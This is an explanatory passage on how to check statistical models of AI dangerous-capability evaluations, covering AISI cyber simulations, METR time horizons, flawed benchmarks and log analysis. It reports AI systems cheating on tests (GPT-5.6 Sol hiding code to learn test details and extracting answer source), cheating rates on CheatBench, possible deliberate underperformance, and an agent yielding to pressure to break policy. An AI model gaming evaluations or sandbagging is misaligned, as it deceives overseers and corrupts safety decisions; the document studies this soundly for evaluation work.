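When a miss would be very harmful, both analyses lead to the same decision. This won't always happen. If a curve were too low for the longest tasks, it might give a 3% probability where a better curve gave 30%, and a developer who acts only at 10% or above would wrongly do nothing.

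### Ten attempts at one task

Some of the most closely watched evaluations have only one task. One example is "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first system to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

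A statistical model that gives all ten attempts the same chance of success would estimate that chance at 30% for the April version. The residual would be zero, as it would for any other result. An analyst can still check the order of the results. If all the completions came at the end, for example, something in the set-up might have changed. But ten attempts at one network can't show how much the success rate would vary between networks.

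The apparent improvement from three completions to six could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.37 (Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. There is some other evidence that the later version is stronger. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done.

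A large p-value doesn't show that two systems are equally capable, and one rule in Luettgau and colleagues' paper could lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that they are. The rule treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one system completes 3 of 10 attempts and another completes 500 of 1,000. The second system's interval, about 47 to 53%, is inside the first's, about 10 to 60%. An analyst following the rule would call the systems equivalent, even though the first system's 10 attempts are too few to tell.

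### Counting completed steps

AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a system completes, which uses the data from failed attempts. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18.

An average of 22 steps measures ability only under further assumptions. It counts every step equally, though one may be routine and the next may require a new idea. The steps also come in sequence, so a system that can't get past step 18 may never show whether it could do step 25. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the April version got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. AISI therefore warns that this failure doesn't necessarily mean the system is bad at attacking industrial systems.

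The step counts allow some checking. If the steps come in a fixed order and a system has the same chance of completing each one after reaching it, Mythos Preview would need a chance of about 97.6% per step to average 22 steps. That implies 4.6 complete runs in ten, but it had three. Opus 4.6 would need about 95.3% to match its own average, which implies two complete runs, but it had none. Neither result is surprising alone, since the probabilities of so few completions are about 25% and 9%. But both systems completed fewer runs than implied, as one would expect if some of the later steps were harder.

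A better check would use the step at which each run stopped. If all seven incomplete runs had stopped at the same step, the equal-difficulty model would be clearly wrong, and the score would depend mainly on whether the system could get past that step. Runs that used up their token budget also need separate treatment. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so some of these runs might have gone further with a larger budget. Statisticians call such results censored, and counting them as final failures underestimates what a system could do with more tokens.

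### When every attempt passes

Results from AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, left even less to check a statistical model against. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to a successful attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December 2026 both Astra systems, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

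Twelve passes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Analysts can't rank the two successful systems by pass rate either, but they can compare them by time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An analyst could model the time to completion, which varies between runs even when every run succeeds, and check whether the model reproduces that variation.

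No such check would have revealed the main flaw in the test. An error in the router's configuration let the systems reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The error was part of the test environment, so it created no differences between attempts that could have exposed it. A statistical model could therefore fit the results perfectly even though the test was easier than the one AISI meant to run.

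The same error makes a failed forecast harder to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no system released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. Two did, so AISI probably underestimated the pace of progress. But the forecast was about the intended version of the test, and nobody yet knows how these systems would perform on it. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test starting positions inside and outside it.

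### AISI's cyber trend

AISI also has a larger suite of narrower cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons in much the same way as METR. Its main figure is the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends".

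This amounts to a predictive check on new data, and both trends failed it. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend, the predicted horizon by then was roughly 40 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months, or 28 minutes with a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview passed every attempt at all six tasks that take people eight hours or more.

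AISI checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one system. Leaving out each system in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single system explains the drop from 8 months. If the November estimate covered a longer period, the different starting date could explain some of the drop. This check can't show whether the trend will continue, because every refit assumes the same exponential curve and draws on the same past systems. A forecast for the next system needs an interval that also allows for how far individual systems usually deviate from the trend.

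Data from outside AISI's suite support the jump for Mythos Preview more strongly than the one for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview's jump is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's tasks. AISI considered it unresolved whether the jump marks the start of a faster trend.

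The task suite was also no longer hard enough to measure these systems. Its longest task takes people 12 hours. GPT-5.5 passed every attempt at five of the six longest tasks within the token limit, and every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. As with METR's suite, the lack of longer tasks leaves the upper ends of the intervals very high. The S-shaped curve may still be right, but these results can't test it on tasks longer than 12 hours, the range that matters here.

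AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes systems comparable over time, but it leads to estimates that understate what they can do. The research firm Lyptus measured the effect of a larger token budget in a separate study with 291 tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. A threshold expressed as a time horizon therefore has to specify the token budget.

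### A randomised trial with novices

Some dangerous-capability evaluations measure how much a system helps people, so the test takers are human. A randomised trial published in 2026 gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI systems from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole workflow. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

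Nine completions are too few to show that AI access had no effect. Under a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI access might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the combined results of the individual tasks. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the posterior is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI access helped is about 85%, and the probability that it at least doubled the success rate is about 13%.

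The extra precision comes from assuming that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. A predictive check on the number of successes for each task in each group would test this assumption. A second check would count how often the same people succeeded at several tasks. If a few skilled participants account for many of the successes and the model treats each person's results as independent, the interval is too narrow.

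The main outcome provides a rough check. If completing the workflow required three tasks, and AI access raised the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.4, given success at the earlier ones, it would raise the completion rate by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The observed ratio was 0.8, but 2.7 is just inside its interval, so the two results don't contradict each other. The researchers also chose the Bayesian analysis after seeing the data, which makes it more useful for planning another trial than for deciding whether these systems were dangerous.

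Evaluations of written work can give a very different impression from evaluations of laboratory work. In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported AISI's finding that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Writing a protocol is a different outcome from completing the laboratory work, so a good statistical model of protocol writing can't replace data on laboratory performance.

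### Official guidance and developers' practice

Official guidance on AI evaluation contains little about checking a fitted statistical model. The closest guidance is in a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 and summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The report recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. It also demonstrates mixed models, which estimate system ability and question difficulty together. It notes that these models need more assumptions than a simple average but provide some ways to check those assumptions.

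NIST also separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The correct error bar in the ten-task example depended on this distinction. Two systems can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A threshold about dangerous work in general requires the second measure, which has larger uncertainty.

Mixed models can also show whether failures are concentrated in particular questions. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of systems averaged about 83%. On one set, results varied more between questions but were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question. On the other, repeated attempts were less consistent. This difference would matter for dangerous tasks, because someone who can retry gains much more when results vary between attempts. However, NIST's examples cover 22 systems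 on three general benchmarks, with hundreds of questions or more and no safety threshold.

NIST has also drafted broader guidance on automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as voluntary practices in three stages, ending with analysis and reporting. NIST wrote in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

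International guidance leaves out most of the cases discussed here. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on the work of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, consider statistical power and compare automated scoring with human judgement. But it excludes the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much AI helps people. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could use residuals or predictive checks as evidence of internal validity, though none of the three requirements names a specific statistical check.

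Some developers' thresholds don't depend on a single capability estimate. Under OpenAI's framework, a system reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra against this standard using benchmarks and expert judgement. An analyst can use residuals to check a model fitted to the benchmark results, but not to check whether the experts interpreted "hardened" correctly.

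Outside evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show how much can depend on the word "hardened". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% on its individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on avoiding detection. Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI later found that the same system could compromise Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a hardened network. However, that simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and the router error made it easier to attack. To compare the two findings, evaluators would need to run the system against the same targets with the same defences.

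## What a good fit cannot show

Like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, many faults leave no trace in the results. To get from "the model fits the results" to "the capability estimate is trustworthy", an analyst needs five further premises:

1. The scores are right, so a pass means that the system did the task and a failure means that it didn't.
2. The system tried to do the tasks and didn't cheat.
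3. The tasks represent the capability that the estimate is supposed to measure.
4. The check would have found a serious fault if there had been one.
5. The next system will resemble the systems whose results the analyst used.

### Scoring errors that affect every system

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects. A system gets the code and a description of the problem, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

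OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 system didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct repairs for lacking details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for more than the stated problem, including one case where the tests covered three bugs and the description mentioned only one of them.

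Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures, so flawed tests could account for most of what looked like the remaining gap in ability.

A statistical model can fit the data closely despite such flaws. If nearly every system fails a problem because its tests are wrong, an item response model gives the problem a very high difficulty, correctly predicts the failures, and leaves tiny residuals. The item-response audits that found wrong answer keys may not catch such a problem, because they look for problems that strong systems fail more often than weak ones.

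FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but rankings stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every system's score by a similar amount. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between systems, but they made the scores understate the share of such problems a system can solve.

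Scoring errors can also make a system look like a weaker one. Suppose a system has a true 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, and longer tasks are more likely to have a broken scorer that rejects everything:

| Task length | True success rate | Tasks with a broken scorer | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 33% | 33% |
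| 8 hours | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 44% | 11% |

The observed pass rates follow METR's curve exactly, but the estimated horizon is two hours, half the true value. Real benchmarks can have this many broken tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

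OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a strong system often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would not accept half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench problems. Some of those solutions may be correct but badly written. Still, correcting only the errors that lower scores can leave the scores too high.

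### Attempts that cheat

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made interim submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

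| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR (2026) considers none of these figures robust. Each of the three rules gives a different table of results, and a curve could fit any of these tables well, so a good fit can't show which rule is right.

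How to count cheating depends on what the estimate is for. If the estimate is meant to show whether the system can do the work by permitted means, counting cheating as success gives a high estimate, while counting it as failure gives a low one, because the system might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Even the low estimate may be too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating, since those attempts count as ordinary passes.

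Discarding the attempts in which the system cheated works only if it cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved honestly. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and lengthens the estimated horizon. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

Cheating also complicates comparisons, because some systems do it much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. These rates may not carry over to other tests, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a system cheats.

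A system may also deliberately underperform, and if it does so evenly across tasks, its results will look like those of a weaker system.

### Reading the logs

To find cheating, someone has to look at what the system did. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely analyse the logs, which record the system's instructions, reasoning and actions, and how it was graded. METR already does some of this. According to its time-horizon page, it flags suspicious runs by hand, with AI systems and with keyword searches, and several people then review them.

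Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which a system plays a customer service agent. They looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks that more capable systems failed more often than less capable ones. AI judges then read the logs and decided whether the grading was right, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer and mistakes in the simulated database.

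Their measure was the share of tasks that a system would pass five times out of five. Across 13 systems, it averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the flawed ones. Part of the rise from 20.8% to 40.0% was inevitable, because they looked for flaws among tasks that systems usually failed, and removing such tasks raises the average. The manual review is the main reason to believe the higher figure.

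The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and break the airline's policy when simulated customers pushed for an exception, even though the two models had similar scores.

Log analysis has its own weaknesses. AI judges make mistakes, and having them read million-token logs several times is expensive. Finding cheating in the logs also doesn't prove that the score is too high. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to count cheating separately in passed and failed attempts, because cheating that nearly always ends in failure does little to raise the score.

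### Tasks that measure something else

Even honest attempts with correct scores may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a measurement has construct validity if it accurately reflects the phenomenon, or construct, they want to measure. Kearns applies the idea to AI benchmarks and points out that people care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics test.

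Training on test material weakens this link, because a system can then pass by reproducing an answer from its training data. SWE-bench problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, and roughly identified the later version of the software that introduced it.

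Such training need not cause any misfit. In the Rasch model, if the training multiplies a system's odds of passing every problem by four, the system's estimated ability rises by ln 4, or about 1.4, and the model fits as well as before. If every system has seen the same problem, its estimated difficulty is low. Residuals can reveal the training only when its effect is uneven, for example if one system passes several very hard problems that equally able systems fail.

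Benchmarks can also overstate real-world ability when no answers have leaked. METR's January note explains that developers can train systems on any task that a program can score. To avoid overstating ability, benchmark builders would have to make scorable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard. METR has also found that systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

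Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that systems can complete. Real use differs from METR's tests in many ways, including who chooses the tasks and how they judge success, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from unrepresentative tasks. But evidence of this kind is necessary, because benchmark results alone can't show how well the benchmark represents other work.

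### Checks that are too weak or too sensitive

A clean check is reassuring only if it has enough power, meaning a high probability of detecting a fault that matters. Suppose a curve predicts a 50% success rate, and an analyst tests this prediction at the 5% significance level. The table shows how often the test would reject the curve:

| Independent results | True rate is 60% | True rate is 51% |
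|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 4% |
| 200 | 79% | 5% |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100% | 81% |

With 20 results, the test usually misses an error of ten percentage points, but with 20,000 it usually rejects a curve that is wrong by one point, an error that will rarely matter. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half, so checks based on them can have even less power.

METR's suite has almost no statistical power to test a curve on the longest tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Suppose a curve predicts a 50% chance of success on each of the five, and each counts as one result. If the curve were right, there would still be about a 6% chance of getting five passes or five failures, so no outcome could reject it at the 5% level.

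It is better to work out first how large an error in the model would change the decision, and then whether the check could detect an error that large. If a developer will add safeguards at a 60% success rate and the curve gives 50%, a ten-point error could change the decision. A check with 20 results could easily miss an error of that size, so passing it is little reassurance. With 20,000 results, the check might fail because of a one-point error, which is too small to be a reason to abandon the curve.

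A small misfit can still have a large effect on the estimate, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on very easy tasks. To find out whether a misfit matters, the analyst can refit the results with a model that removes it and see whether the decision changes.

### Saturated benchmarks and new kinds of system

On a saturated benchmark, a model can fit well and still say little about which of the strongest systems is more capable.

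*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the way systems solve easy problems can provide the missing information. The researchers grouped systems by half-year of release. They treated a problem as saturated if the three strongest systems from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then predicted each newer system's ability on the harder problems using only the transcripts of its correct solutions to saturated problems.

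The best method had an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs. Across 16 systems, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new system the average ability of the earlier ones. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability. By subject, the improvement over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline is also easy to beat, because newer systems are usually better than older ones. One that assumed the usual rate of progress would have been harder to beat.

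The method failed badly on the first reasoning systems in the study, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers applied it to systems from early 2025, it underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In a Rasch model, an error of that size would turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted chance of 5 to 11%. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error, but the error remained much larger than for the other systems.

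A check on the study's earlier systems could not have revealed this failure, because none of them was a reasoning system. Similarly, a trend's good fit to past data doesn't show that its forecasts will be right. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded both of AISI's trends, and growth curves that fitted METR's past data about equally well gave very different forecasts.

### Revising the model until it passes

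Analysts should revise a model that fails a check, as Box recommended. But if they keep revising it and repeating the check on the same data, passing becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a wrong model has a 20% chance of passing. An analyst who tries ten wrong models has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of finding at least one that passes, if the outcomes are independent. Models fitted to the same data tend to fail together, so the real probability would usually be lower, but still above 20%. Readers who see only the final model can't account for the others.

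Choices about the data create the same problem. An analyst who picked a rule for handling cheating after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's results could have reported either 11 hours or more than 270 hours. METR already had a standard rule, which makes it harder to choose a convenient answer.

Analysts can reduce this freedom with little effort by stating in advance which results they will exclude, which checks they will run, and what would count as failure. Nobody can foresee every fault or every way of cheating, so analysts should still be able to add checks later, provided they say which ones they hadn't planned.

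A stronger safeguard is to test the final model on fresh data. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators who analyze logs test their classification rules on logs they didn't use to write the rules. Fresh data can take a lot of time and work to collect, though. METR says that evaluating one system typically takes at least one to two weeks, even when the tasks are already built, and new long tasks also need people to attempt them. The data also stop being fresh once the analyst uses them to revise the model.

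Publishing the result of every attempt lets other people run checks that the original analysts didn't consider. Nguyen and Fithian could refit METR's curves because METR publishes its data. A table of passes and failures reveals little about the tasks, but it doesn't show whether a system cheated or a scorer made a mistake. Outsiders need the logs to check for those problems, but publishing logs can leak answers into future training data or expose trade secrets and private information. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

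Evaluators may also need a developer's permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why imperfect checks are still useful

These problems mostly weaken the evidence from a check that a model passes. A failed check can still reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the error bar. For example, Nguyen and Fithian showed that repeated attempts are far from independent, which you can't detect from an error bar calculated by assuming independence.

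Statistical patterns can also help people decide which tasks to inspect, as they did on τ-Bench Airline. Without that inspection, an evaluator could have run all 50 tasks a thousand times and gotten a very precise score on a test in which half the tasks were flawed.
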